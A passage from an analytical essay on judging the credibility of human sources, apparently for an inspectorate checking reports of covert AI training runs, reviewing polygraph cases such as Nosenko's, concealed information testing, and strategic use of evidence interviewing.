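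The failure had causes besides the polygraph. *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, a news report from 2006, describes a Senate committee's finding that using the exile group's information on biological weapons was "a serious error". Five Republican members, however, thought that the group's defectors had played little role in the agencies' judgements. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) blamed poor collection of information, errors of analysis, and a failure to make clear how much rested on assumptions. It did not list the polygraph among the main causes.

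The same exile group produced Adnan Ihsan al-Haideri, who said he had visited 20 secret nuclear, biological and chemical weapons facilities in Iraq. The American Conservative's *John Hannah* reprints an account of the case by the news agency Knight Ridder. In December 2001, al-Haideri showed deception on a CIA polygraph test. Three days later, the New York Times published his claims, and in September 2002 the White House included them in a background paper for a Bush speech to the United Nations. In January 2004, he went back to Iraq with US weapons inspectors and could not identify a single illicit site.

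Later events were consistent with al-Haideri's test result, but the result did little to stop his story. The exile group did not need the CIA to accept him, because it had other outlets. In a letter to Senate staff in June 2002, it listed 108 articles in leading Western media to which it said it had supplied information, and said it had given the same information to officials at the White House and the Pentagon. If an inspectorate turned away a source, the source might likewise take the story to a newspaper or a friendly government, and people there might never hear about the failed test.

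### Yuri Nosenko's three series of tests

Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the Soviet security service, the KGB, offered information to the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected there in February 1964. By then, the CIA officers in charge of his case had decided that the KGB had planted him. They relied heavily on Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected in December 1961. Golitsyn believed that the KGB was running an enormous campaign to deceive the West and had sent Nosenko to discredit him. Sceptics inside the CIA called this theory the Monster Plot. *The Monster Plot*, a declassified internal CIA study begun in 1976, describes what happened when Nosenko took the polygraph.

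The first tests took place on 4 April 1964. The officers in charge wanted to break Nosenko and had told the examiner to tell him he had failed, whatever the charts showed. Nosenko had been drinking and had taken an unidentified drug. In the House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Testimony of John Hart*, Hart, the retired CIA officer who carried out the 1976 study, said that the CIA also attached an extra device to Nosenko and told him it would read his brainwaves, solely to make him more tense.

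The examiner reported that Nosenko had undoubtedly attempted deception, and accused him of being a Soviet agent. Senior officials learned only that the test had produced "significant reactions", not how the examiner had conducted it. Nosenko then spent 1,277 days in confinement, and interrogators questioned him on only 292 of them. The officers had planned to lock him up before the test, so it was not the reason for his confinement, but it gave them a scientific-looking result to show their superiors.

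In October 1966 Nosenko spent more than 28 hours on the polygraph over seven days, in addition to 15 hours of ordinary interrogation. Between sessions, guards sometimes left him strapped in a chair for four or five hours. His interrogators doubted even his name, so the examiner went through the alphabet twice to find the first letter of his given name. Nosenko, whose given name was Yuri, became most tense at S, or perhaps T, both times. The interrogators admitted this method might not give valid results, but thought it would show him how much they doubted him and might help them find out who he really was. A CIA polygraph official told the 1976 investigators that such long sessions can cause pain and produce reactions unrelated to deception.

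The CIA's Office of Security took over the case in 1967 and questioned Nosenko again from the beginning. In August 1968 Nosenko cooperated in a new test with about 60 relevant questions, and the examiner concluded that he had been substantially truthful. When the office reread the old charts in 1976, it found that the April 1964 charts did not contain enough data to support a conclusion of deception, and it endorsed the 1968 finding that he had passed.

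Golitsyn had received the opposite treatment. The CIA had already accepted him as genuine when it tested him in March 1962. Officers feared that he would stop cooperating if they offended him, so they told the examiner not to reveal any signs of deception to him, however clear. The first day's test was in English, which he spoke poorly, and the polygraph malfunctioned. After a second test in Russian, the examiner told him that the results were favourable. A CIA reviewer later found that Golitsyn had not reacted noticeably to any question, and the reviewer could not tell which questions the examiner had meant as comparison questions. The charts did not indicate that Golitsyn was a Soviet plant, but the reviewer refused to treat the examination as conclusive. The CIA nevertheless gave Golitsyn large numbers of secret files and let him help assess Nosenko.

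The CIA concluded that all the tests on both men before 1968 were invalid. It also found that no evidence had emerged to support the charge against Nosenko. His information led to the discovery of 52 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow and to the conviction of a highly placed Soviet agent in a Western European government. His accusers replied that the KGB could have sacrificed such information to make him credible, but Hart knew of no precedent for a sacrifice on that scale.

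Nosenko's 1964 and 1966 tests were interrogations with a polygraph attached, so even if they are counted as false positives, they provide little evidence of how accurate a proper examination would have been. He passed in 1968, but that test was part of the reinvestigation after which the CIA accepted him, so it is not an independent check on that decision. The office that endorsed the 1968 test in 1976 had also carried it out.

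It was not absurd to suspect that Nosenko was a plant. In 1976 the CIA knew of no KGB officer sent to discredit an earlier defector. But in 1987, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, the KGB sent the CIA a false defector, Aleksandr Zhomov, to protect a spy inside the agency. The officers' mistake with Nosenko was to treat their suspicion as fact and then use the polygraph to try to make him confess.

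### Double agents in Korea, Cuba and elsewhere

Sullivan's main example of success comes from the Korean War. South Korea had been running an operation that sent spy teams into the North. A new CIA chief arrived in Seoul in 1951 and ordered polygraph tests for returning team members and others involved. The CIA discovered that the Chinese had taken over the operation and that many of the agents were dead or working for the other side. As a result, the agency greatly increased its use of the polygraph on foreign agents over the next several years.

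Sullivan joined the CIA 17 years after these events, and he gives no questions, charts or numbers. The examiners may have read the charts correctly, or one frightened agent may have confessed during the interview and exposed the rest. The discovery therefore doesn't show whether the test caught most of the doubled agents or only one.

The CIA's agents in Cuba deceived it for much longer. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in June 1987 and told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was loyal to Fidel Castro. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012), drawing on a book by a former CIA analyst, reports that there were four dozen such double agents over almost three decades. Anderson and Van Atta's *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* reports that Castro responded by publishing stories about half a dozen "heroic" double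 agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* describes a press conference in Havana where ten double agents displayed radios hidden in a picnic basket and toolboxes, which they said the CIA had given them. One said he had received a CIA medal.

None of these accounts gives a polygraph result for the Cuban agents, although some of them probably took a test, since the CIA was testing foreign agents throughout this period. They may have passed, or they may have failed and kept their jobs because the officers who had recruited them explained the failures away. The case therefore counts against the CIA's vetting as a whole, but nobody can say how much the polygraph was to blame.

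Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, found a similar failure in East Germany, where all of the agency's recruits were double agents. The Washington Free Beacon reports that he also found that officers in the Soviet Union kept handling agents they knew were frauds. A more accurate test would not have solved that problem.

The CIA also had to judge whether Aspillaga, himself a defector, was credible. A former US counterintelligence official warned in 1987 that he might be misleading the Americans. According to Anderson and Van Atta, the CIA believed him because he supplied enough names and dates, which an agency can compare with its own files. His story then gained support when the Cuban government put its agents on television.

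### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Public cases can't establish how often the polygraph fails with insider sources, because they are a small and unrepresentative share of the people tested. Calculating the failure rate would require a complete list of those people, the result for each, and independent proof of who was lying.

Suppose an agency tests 500 sources, of whom 50 are lying. The test catches 40 of the liars, and the agency quietly drops them. Three of the ten liars who pass later cause a public scandal, and the other seven are never exposed. A newspaper reader could honestly report knowing of three liars who passed and none who failed, although the test caught 80 per cent of the liars. A retired examiner from the agency might just as honestly recall the 40 who failed, including some dramatic confessions, and know nothing of the seven who were never exposed.

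Honest sources who fail the polygraph are even harder to find, because an agency usually ends contact with a source it thinks is lying. Nosenko was an exception because his case divided the CIA for years and Hart's team had ten safes of documents to examine.

The tests also differed too much to combine. Harith's covered specific claims, while Nosenko's in 1966 mixed questions about his identity with hostile interrogation. Even a full list of results would mostly show how differently examiners use the polygraph.

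### Countermeasures and state-trained sources

Countermeasures are deliberate efforts to change a test's result. The National Research Council's 2003 review described them as a potentially serious threat to the polygraph, because people can consciously alter all of the bodily signals it records. In some laboratory experiments, guilty participants used them to avoid detection. The review could not establish from the research whether countermeasures would also fool an examiner who was looking for them.

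Someone who invents a story to get asylum usually has to prepare alone, but an intelligence service can choose whom to send, spend months preparing them, and learn from earlier agents. If the CIA tested several of Cuba's agents, for instance, each could have told Havana what the examiner asked. The service can also supply accurate information along with the false, so that the agent has to lie about very little. Moscow did this with the double agents it ran against the CIA in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

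Training to beat the polygraph does not always work. Sullivan reports that in 1979 a CIA examiner caught a Czech double agent who had received such training and had worked with the FBI for four years. According to Sullivan, Czech intelligence was the only service that trained its agents this way at the time. The case is encouraging, but the CIA could only know about trained agents whom it had caught or somebody else had exposed. If the training had worked for another Czech agent, the files might list that agent as a reliable source who had passed.

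The possibility of training can also make a pass impossible to interpret. The DIA's suspicion about Harith was reasonable, but an agency can explain away any inconvenient pass by assuming that the source was trained. Nosenko's accusers similarly dismissed support for his information. When another source confirmed what he had told them, they took this as a sign that the other source was also part of the plot. If examiners think a pass could mean either honesty or excellent preparation, they need other evidence to decide which, and the test has contributed very little.

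The polygraph would therefore be least useful with the sources who could do an inspectorate the most damage. If passing the test were enough to trigger a search, a state would have a strong incentive to prepare several sources to take it.

### Admissions and deterrence

People who defend the polygraph often cite the admissions it produces. A test's utility is what it achieves through admissions or deterrence, whether or not its readings are valid. Sullivan lists several cases. In 1985, CIA employee Sharon Scranage confessed to spying for Ghana after five days of testing and interrogation. Another employee admitted to taking part in a bank robbery after passing an entry test but before starting work. In 1977, an employee admitted during a routine test to passing secrets to a foreign intelligence officer.

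For many years, admissions also seem to have mattered more to the CIA than charts. In 1968 the head of its polygraph unit told Sullivan that 92 per cent of applicants got through, and that most of the other 8 per cent were rejected because of something they had revealed in connection with the test. Nobody lost a job or a clearance without admitting to something disqualifying. This protected honest people whose charts were misread, because they had nothing disqualifying to admit.

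An admission is more useful than a polygraph chart because investigators can often check it. If the engineer who reported the training run admits during the polygraph interview that they invented the minister's approval, the inspectorate can correct the report and still investigate the run. The chart alone would show at most that something was wrong with the engineer's answers.

Don Grubin, a British forensic psychiatrist, has reported many more disclosures from sex offenders on probation who take polygraph tests than from those who do not. This is better evidence than a list of successes because it includes a comparison group. But offenders on probation are in a very different position from insiders. They have a known conviction, and a probation officer supervises them for months or years, whereas the engineer is a volunteer who can stop replying.

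SECOM, the US intelligence community's security committee, made a stronger claim in a report intended to demonstrate that polygraph testing obtains relevant security information "that would be unavailable otherwise". The report expressly did not address the polygraph's scientific reliability. Its evidence consisted of actual cases, including attempts by foreign services to penetrate US intelligence agencies. Such cases can show that people confessed during polygraph examinations, but not that they would have kept quiet in a skilled interview without a polygraph.

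Critics doubt that the readings themselves contribute anything. A person who believes that a machine can detect lies may confess even if the machine does nothing. The National Research Council found many anecdotes about admissions, but no evidence that people make them more readily with a real polygraph than with an inert one they believe is real. A fair experiment would give the same interview to people with a working polygraph, with a fake one and with none. If the working and fake polygraphs produced the same number of true admissions, the benefit would come from what people believed about the machine. If the interview without a machine did as well, there would be no reason to use either polygraph.

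This kind of utility also depends on people continuing to trust the test. An intelligence service that has read the research has less reason to fear the polygraph than a nervous engineer does. Deterrence depends on the same trust. Sullivan reports that many CIA employees told him they had avoided misconduct because they expected a polygraph test. A rule that every source must take one might deter some fabricators. It could also deter honest insiders, who would be risking their freedom to report a violation and might then fail the test.

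Pressure for admissions can also produce false ones. For years, Nosenko's interrogators used the polygraph to try to get him to confess that the KGB had sent him, but he never did. If he had, the CIA would probably have recorded the case as one of its greatest polygraph successes, and the confession would have seemed to confirm the results of the tests he had failed.

A true admission can also have unwanted effects. Edward Lee Howard, a CIA officer, admitted to drug use and criminal activity during a polygraph test in 1983. The agency fired him, and he later defected to the Soviet Union.

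### False reassurance after a pass

Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer whom the KGB wanted to protect by sending Zhomov, passed two polygraph tests while he was working for the Russians. After Ames was arrested in 1994, Sullivan writes, examiners became so afraid of passing another spy that "inconclusive" became their preferred verdict, and one manager ordered further testing for every subject, however good the charts were. More people lost the chance of a clearance without having admitted anything. Sullivan thinks an honest person now has no better chance of passing than a dishonest one.

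Harith's case suggests a simpler precaution: keeping the record of a pass with the other evidence about the source. Suppose his debriefer had thought there was an 80 per cent chance he was lying. If the test catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly fails 16 per cent of honest people, a pass would reduce that chance to 49 per cent. If training had lowered the detection rate to 40 per cent, a pass would reduce the chance only to 74 per cent.

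| Chance of lying before the test | After a pass, if the test catches 80% of liars | After a pass, if it catches 40% of liars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 42% |
| 80% | 49% | 74% |

These figures are only illustrative, and nobody recorded the debriefer's estimate as a number. But they show why the DIA's first report was misleading even though it described the test result correctly. Readers who learned only that Harith had passed would become more confident in him. If they had also known that his debriefer suspected coaching, they should have remained doubtful and asked which parts of the story the examiner had covered.

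## Testing for hidden knowledge instead of lying

Harith's debriefer suspected that someone had coached him, but a test of whether his report was true could not show who. The concealed information test (CIT), called the guilty knowledge test in older papers, instead measures whether a person recognises a detail that only someone involved would know. Unlike the comparison question test (CQT), it does not require anyone to lie. Some examiners ask for a "no" to every option, but the test also works when people stay silent or repeat the options aloud.

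### How the test works

*Trial by Polygraph* (Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and Kremnitzer, 2002) explains the test with an imaginary bank robbery. The thief escaped in a Honda, and the police have kept this secret. The examiner reads a suspect a list of car makes: Nissan, Honda, Toyota, Ford and Chrysler. A suspect who knows nothing about the robbery has no reason to react differently to the Honda. The thief recognises it, and people react more strongly to things that mean something to them, such as their own name. In this reaction, which psychologists call an orienting response, the skin sweats more, breathing becomes weaker and the heart slows.

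The reaction comes from recognition, so it does not depend on fear. A frightened but innocent suspect, who might fail the CQT, should react about equally to all five cars.

One question proves little, because even an innocent person will react most strongly to one of the options. If there are six and all look equally plausible, the chance that it is the correct one is 1 in 6. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, in *The Guilty Knowledge Test (GKT) as an Application of Psychophysiology*, therefore consider a single presentation of one question insufficient. With several questions about different details, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the correct option every time is the product of the individual chances, provided that the reactions are independent.

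| Questions with six options each | Chance that an innocent person reacts most to every correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6, or 17% |
| 2 | 1/36, or 2.8% |
| 3 | 1/216, or 0.5% |
| 4 | 1/1,296, or 0.08% |

Examiners seldom require the strongest reaction to be to the correct answer on every question, because too many guilty people would pass. Someone who reacts most strongly to the correct answer 70 per cent of the time would do so on four questions in a row only 24 per cent of the time. A common scoring rule, which the psychologist David Lykken proposed in 1959, gives two points if the correct answer produces the strongest reaction and one point if it produces the second strongest. If the total exceeds the number of questions, the examiner infers that the person recognised the correct answers. With four questions of six options each, an innocent person would score more than four points by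 chance about 6 per cent of the time.

So an examiner can calculate the false positive rate in advance, which is impossible with the CQT. The calculation is wrong if one option stands out for some other reason. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues recommend trying the questions on people who know nothing about the crime, to see whether they can guess the answers and to check that no option excites them.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

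The National Research Council found a median accuracy index (A) of 0.88 in 13 sets of CIT results, against 0.85 for the CQT. The difference was not statistically significant, and the averages were closer together than the medians. The committee called the evidence for the CIT's advantage "suggestive but far from conclusive".

Ben-Shakhar and Elaad (2003), in *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the guilty knowledge test*, pooled 80 laboratory studies that measured sweating. On average, the scores of people with and without the hidden knowledge were 1.55 standard deviations apart. In studies with a mock crime the gap was 2.09. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of d standard deviations converts to the accuracy index as follows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

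A = Φ(d / √2)

This gives an A of 0.86 for all the studies and 0.93 for the mock-crime studies. The average gap was much larger for tests with at least five questions (2.35, or an A of 0.95) than for shorter tests (1.29, or an A of 0.82).

Other researchers measure the P300, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after someone sees or hears something significant. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, in *Decoding deception with the P300*, pooled 54 experiments and found a gap of 1.59, almost the same as for sweating. Most P300 experiments compare each person's reactions to the correct and incorrect options and include no innocent participants, so they cannot directly measure how often innocent people fail.

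The CIT's main advantage in the laboratory is that few innocent people fail. Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka (2019), in *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, cite an analysis in which 4.1 per cent of innocent participants failed and 19.4 per cent of guilty ones passed. Guilty participants were therefore about 20 times as likely to fail as innocent ones. At that rate, if one in ten people tested is hiding the knowledge, a person who fails has a 69 per cent chance of hiding it, about twice the figure for the CQT.

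But these experiments are easier than real cases because the experimenters make sure that guilty participants learn the details and innocent ones do not. Sweating is also an unreliable measure for some people. Matsuda and colleagues estimate that about 25 per cent of people show no usable response. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, nine of 28 participants showed no sweating response in at least one condition, and breathing did not reveal hidden knowledge at all.

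### Eye tracking compared with the polygraph

In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, researchers in Poland gave 39 people a polygraph CIT and an eye-tracking CIT. Twenty of them first carried out a mock crime. They put on a cap and gloves, took a key from a lecturer's jacket, entered the lecturer's office, copied exam questions from a Gmail account and left the copy in a black bag. The other 19 waited for 15 minutes and learned nothing about the crime.

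The eye-tracking test showed four pictures at once, such as a hoodie, a bandana, a ski mask and the cap. A camera recorded where people looked, for how long and how wide their pupils were. Software classified 37 of the 39 participants correctly, including all the innocent ones. The polygraph examiner classified 30 of 34 correctly and failed two of the 17 innocent people. Two is about the number expected by chance, since the scoring rule for four questions with five options each gives a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

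The researchers had excluded five polygraph recordings, three from guilty people and two from innocent ones, after an examiner noticed deep breathing or hand movements that looked like countermeasures. If these count as tests without a verdict, the polygraph was right about 30 of 39 people, or 77 per cent. Among the usable recordings, the two methods did not differ statistically significantly in accuracy.

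Even a significant difference would not have shown that eye movements are a better measure than sweat, because the eye-tracking test had seven questions while the polygraph test had four, and only the eye-tracking test let people compare the pictures side by side. The researchers also tried three kinds of software with many settings and seem to have chosen the best based on its results for the same 39 people, so its accuracy of 95 per cent is likely to fall with new people. The other two kinds got only 64 and 74 per cent right. *You really don’t recognise him?* (2025), which analysed maps of where people looked, reached about 85 per cent.

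The Polish researchers suggest that eye movements are harder to control than breathing, but they did not train anybody to beat the test. Besides hiding recognition, a planted source might try to make the examiner believe something false. In *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, participants facing a live questioner either concealed which card they had picked or tried to make the questioner believe it was a different one. Earlier research had found that these two kinds of deception produce different eye movements, so software trained on one might miss the other.

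### Use by police, and its limits

Few investigations supply enough material for a CIT. The police need several details that the culprit noticed and still remembers, and that no innocent suspect has heard. By one estimate, only 13.1 per cent of the FBI's polygraph cases had the four details needed for a proper test. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, thinks habit limits the test's use more than a shortage of details does, since only five of 20 certified American polygraph schools formally taught the method.

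He points to Japan, where the police use no other polygraph test and examine about 5,000 people a year. Honts and colleagues answer that this is only 0.6 per cent of the 817,338 crimes that Japan investigated in 2018. Their comparison exaggerates the test's rarity, because nobody would have considered using any polygraph for many of those crimes. The Japanese figures show that police can often find usable details, but not how often the verdicts are right. When 36 Japanese examiners judged charts from 152 people without knowing who was guilty, they identified 86.4 per cent of the guilty and 94.5 per cent of the innocent, excluding the fifth of cases they found inconclusive. However, those charts also came from a mock crime rather than real investigations.

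Ben-Shakhar found only two published studies of accuracy in real cases, both from the Israeli police. Innocent people rarely failed (2 per cent in one study and 5 per cent in the other), but many guilty people passed. The share who passed was 20 per cent in the study that measured sweating and breathing, and much larger in the one that measured only sweating. Both studies used about two questions per person, asked straight after a CQT, when reactions may have weakened. A better test might miss fewer guilty people, but nobody has shown this with real suspects.

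Forgetting also causes misses. In experiments with a delay of one or two weeks, participants forgot minor details, such as a picture on the wall, and no longer reacted to them, but they still reacted to central ones, such as the weapon.

Innocent people can also fail if they have learned details of the crime. In two experiments, innocent participants who knew the details reacted as strongly as guilty ones when tested immediately. Some researchers have tried asking about actions ("Did you kill him with a knife?") instead of facts, but in one study half of the informed innocent people still failed. Interrogators can leak details themselves. Moshe Azaria, an Israeli man with a mild intellectual disability, confessed to murdering a boy. In a CIT soon afterwards, he reacted more strongly to a false description of the killing than to the true one, but the court that convicted him never heard about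 the test. After the test, his interrogators apparently fed him the real details, which would have made another CIT worthless.

Guilty people can beat the CIT by making themselves react to the wrong options, for example by biting their tongue or counting backwards in sevens. In experiments by Honts and others with the CQT and CIT, examiners misjudged 50 to 70 per cent of guilty participants who used such methods. Two studies found that mental tricks did not affect the breathing measure. Some P300 tests are harder to beat, but not impossible.

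### Knowledge that a source shows and knowledge that a source hides

Unlike a crime suspect, who denies knowing the details, an engineer who reports a training run is eager to give them, so inspectors can simply ask what the entrance to the server hall looks like or which company supplied the cooling system. Japanese examiners drop any question whose answer the person admits knowing, because recognizing the answer would then reveal nothing. An open question is also harder to guess than one with six options, and the engineer may mention something the inspectors did not know.

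Whether inspectors ask openly or use a CIT, knowledge of the site can separate employees from outsiders, but not honest employees from planted ones. Suppose 100 people send reports about a data centre. Sixty are honest employees, ten are employees whom a state has sent, and 30 are outsiders who invented their stories. If the accuracy of the Japanese examiners applied here, the results would be roughly these:

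| Source | Number before the test | Number who recognise details of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Honest employee | 60 | 52 |
| Planted employee | 10 | 9 |
| Outsider | 30 | 2 |

The test usefully removes almost all the outsiders, but it can't separate honest employees from planted ones, because both know the building equally well (the likelihood ratio between them is 1). There are still about six honest employees for every planted one, and with the outsiders gone, planted sources rise from 10 to 14 per cent of the group. An inspectorate that treats knowledge of the site as proof of honesty would therefore be slightly worse protected against them than it thinks.

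The CIT could help if inspectors already know a specific fact that a planted source is hiding. Suppose a government tells the inspectorate that an intelligence officer has been meeting someone from the data centre, and supplies the officer's photograph and false name, the restaurant where they met and the messaging app they used. The engineer denies any contact with the officer. The examiner could mix each of these details with five false ones. An honest engineer should show no consistent pattern of responses, while one sent by this officer should recognise most of the true details.

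An inspectorate would rarely have such precise information, and using it in a test would reveal it to the person being tested. A planted source who saw the officer's photograph could warn the officer that inspectors had identified him. Even if the source passed, a different officer could have sent them.

Recognition can also have an innocent explanation. In Japanese courts, lawyers discussing CIT results ask whether the defendant could have heard the detail from interrogators, guessed it, or cared about it for private reasons. An honest engineer might recognise the officer as a friendly stranger from a conference, or as the data centre's head of security.

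If the inspectors do not know the detail, they could try a searching CIT, in which the examiner lists possibilities and looks for the one that draws a different reaction. Japanese police use it to look for missing people by naming one city after another. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (2024), Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues moved a dot across a map in front of 81 people, some of whom knew where an imaginary terrorist attack would take place. Only those people reacted as the dot passed the target. In an earlier P300 experiment, researchers detected ten of 12 people who had planned a mock attack, with no false positives, but identified only 21 of the 36 details they sought.

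To find out who sent the engineer, an examiner could read out the names of six intelligence services. But an honest engineer might react to the name of one service because his or her mother comes from that country. The alphabet search for Nosenko's given name was a test of this kind, and it pointed to the wrong letter.

A forced choice test might also reveal hidden membership of an organisation without a polygraph. People who deny knowing something have to guess the answers to questions about it. Someone who does not know should get about half of the two-option questions right, while someone hiding the knowledge may avoid the correct answers too often. With 20 such questions, a person guessing at random would get five or fewer right only about 2 per cent of the time. In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* (Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues, 2024), 277 students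 denied attending their own college, to simulate suspected members of a terrorist organisation. The test worked about as well as it does for hidden memories of an event. But a trained source could defeat it by choosing answers at random, if they can do that convincingly, and the inspectors would again need to know facts about the organisation that outsiders do not.

None of these methods would help much with a fabricated event. If the engineer invented the minister's approval, there is no real date or signature for the examiner to mix in with false ones. The methods would not help much with an honest mistake either, because the engineer would not be hiding anything.

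The better candidate for a CIT may be a manager at the data centre who denies that the training run took place. If the engineer has told the inspectors the run's internal code name, an examiner could include that name among five invented ones. A reaction to the real name would support the engineer's report, especially if the manager also recognised other secret details. But if only a few employees knew the code name, asking about it could reveal who had talked.

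## Strategic use of evidence

Inspectors may know something about a site without the source realising it. In strategic use of evidence (SUE), the interviewer holds back what they know until the person has given an account, and then compares the account with the evidence. Psychologists at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden developed the method for questioning criminal suspects.

### Why liars and truth-tellers should answer differently

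Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, predicted that a thief who had left fingerprints on a briefcase in a shop would try to keep such facts from the interviewer. The thief would leave out the shop when asked what they did that day, and might deny going there when asked directly. An innocent customer who touched the same briefcase has no reason to hide this and will probably mention it.

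This difference disappears if the interviewer begins with the fingerprints. The thief then knows what the story has to explain, and can say that they moved the briefcase to reach a shelf. Hartwig cites a study of 182 American interrogations in which the police typically opened with their evidence. According to *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, pressing people with too much evidence early also often produces unreliable statements. If the interviewer waits, the thief may claim never to have entered the shop, which contradicts the fingerprints. Researchers call this a statement-evidence inconsistency.

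Suspects who think the evidence against them is weak tend to withhold information, while those who think it is strong reveal more, according to *Scientific Interrogation* (Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include two developers of the strategic use of evidence (SUE) method. SUE therefore depends on liars underestimating how much the interviewer knows.

The technique also depends on honest people talking freely. In one of Hartwig's experiments, 83 per cent of the innocent suspects thought the interviewer would believe them, and many gave reasons such as "I was innocent and it was showing". Researchers attribute this confidence partly to a belief that the world is just and honest people get what they deserve. *Do Black and White Innocent Mock Suspects Differ* (Wyler, Liebrenz and Oswald, 2025) cites research that found this belief to be weaker among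 Black people than among white people. An engineer whose government imprisons informants may also doubt that telling the truth will protect them.

### The interview, step by step

Before the interview, the interviewer chooses a piece of evidence that suggests wrongdoing without proving it, since the method is unnecessary when there is proof. For example, a witness may have seen the suspect's car near a burglary. The interviewer then lists the possible innocent explanations: the suspect lent the car to someone, the suspect was visiting a friend nearby, or the witness mistook another car for it.

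The interview begins with a free account. The interviewer asks the suspect to describe the whole day in their own words, interrupts as little as possible and does not mention the car.

The interviewer then asks more specific questions, still without revealing the evidence. They ask whether the suspect owns a car, what it looks like, whether the suspect used it that day, where they drove, and whether anyone else had the keys. These questions rule out innocent explanations one at a time. A suspect who has said that nobody else drives the car would have to change their story to claim later that a brother borrowed it.

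The interviewer discloses the evidence only after this, usually in stages from vague to precise. A planning tool called the Evidence Framing Matrix sorts possible wordings by the strength of the source named and the amount of detail given. In an example from *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij and colleagues, 2022), the interviewer first mentions information that the suspect recently visited the central station, and ends by revealing camera footage of the suspect collecting a package from a deposit box there at 7.30 p.m. on 24 August. Liars contradict their own earlier answers if they admit a little more at each stage, or the evidence if they keep denying everything.

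The interviewer then asks the suspect to explain any contradictions, without accusing them of lying. Pérez-Campos Mayoral and colleagues insist on this step because honest people also forget details and confuse the order of events. They also oppose using false evidence.

### The founding experiments

Hartwig first tested how well police officers detected lies without the method. Thirty officers with an average of almost 22 years' experience each questioned a student who had or had not taken part in a mock drug deal. They could ask whatever they liked, but their judgements were right only 56.7 per cent of the time. They did equally badly when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

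The next experiment changed only the timing of disclosure. Some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, and others visited the same shop on an innocent errand that involved touching the briefcase. Witness statements placed all of them in the shop, and their fingerprints were on the briefcase, so the evidence was accurate for both guilty and innocent students. Interviewers revealed the evidence at either the beginning or the end of the interview, and other students judged the videos.

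Those who watched the late-disclosure interviews were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.2 per cent for early disclosure. (The abstract of Hartwig's thesis gives 61.7 and 42.9 per cent, for a slightly smaller sample.) With late disclosure, they recognised 67.6 per cent of the lies and 53.8 per cent of the truths. Simply disclosing the evidence late therefore gave a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, not much better than the 1.2 that people achieve without any method.

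The best-known result comes from a third experiment, which Hartwig ran with Pär Anders Granhag, Leif Strömwall and Ola Kronkvist. Each of 82 Swedish police trainees questioned one mock suspect in a similar theft. Half of the trainees had first spent about three hours learning to plan questions around the evidence and practising on each other. This half judged 85.4 per cent of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1 per cent for the others.

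The interviews themselves changed as the theory predicts. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, while truth-tellers did not. Trained interviewers were also more likely to judge a suspect deceptive the more the suspect contradicted the evidence. Untrained interviewers' judgments were not significantly linked to these contradictions.

Trained interviewers caught 86 per cent of the liars and wrongly disbelieved 15 per cent of the truth-tellers, so they were about 5.7 times as likely to disbelieve a liar as a truth-teller. The comparison question polygraph's defenders report results equivalent to a ratio of about 4.8. If one source in ten were lying, a source the trained interviewers disbelieved would have a 39 per cent chance of being a liar, and one they believed would have a 1.8 per cent chance. But the trained group questioned only 41 people,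 and the 15 per cent was three truth-tellers out of 20. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent.

### Later studies and the developers' role in them

Results with American law enforcement officers were weaker. In *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence technique* (Luke, Hartwig and Joseph, 2016), a study funded by the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, trained officers were right 65 per cent of the time and untrained officers 43 per cent. The improvement was large, but trained officers still misjudged about one person in three. Many were experienced and may already have had their own ways of interviewing, which might explain why they gained less than the Swedish trainees. An inspectorate would probably hire experienced people too, so the American figure may be the better guide.

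Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects*, tested the method with 78 interviewers in China who had no police background. One group received no training, and a second received written and video instruction. A third received the same instruction and then practised on two AI-generated suspects, with feedback after each interview. Each interviewer then had up to ten minutes to question a person playing a suspect who had left a backpack at a railway station. The liars played someone who had left a bomb in it, and the truth-tellers played someone who had forgotten an ordinary bag. Each group interviewed 13 liars and 13 truth-tellers.

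| Training | Liars caught | Truth-tellers believed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Instruction | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 61.5% |
| Instruction and AI practice | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88.5% |

Training hardly changed how many liars the interviewers caught. Nearly all of the improvement came from interviewers believing more of the honest people, which would help an inspectorate that does not want to turn away real witnesses. However, the difference between instruction and no training was not statistically significant, and the advantage of AI practice over instruction alone narrowly missed significance.

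It is also unclear why the training worked. Liars produced an average of 4.5 statement-evidence inconsistencies whether or not their interviewer had practised with the AI suspects, and truth-tellers produced fewer than one. Yet interviewers who had received only instruction still disbelieved seven of the 13 honest people, which suggests that drawing out a contradiction and judging it correctly are separate skills. Li and colleagues found no significant evidence that accuracy improved because interviewers disclosed evidence in stages or relied more on inconsistencies.

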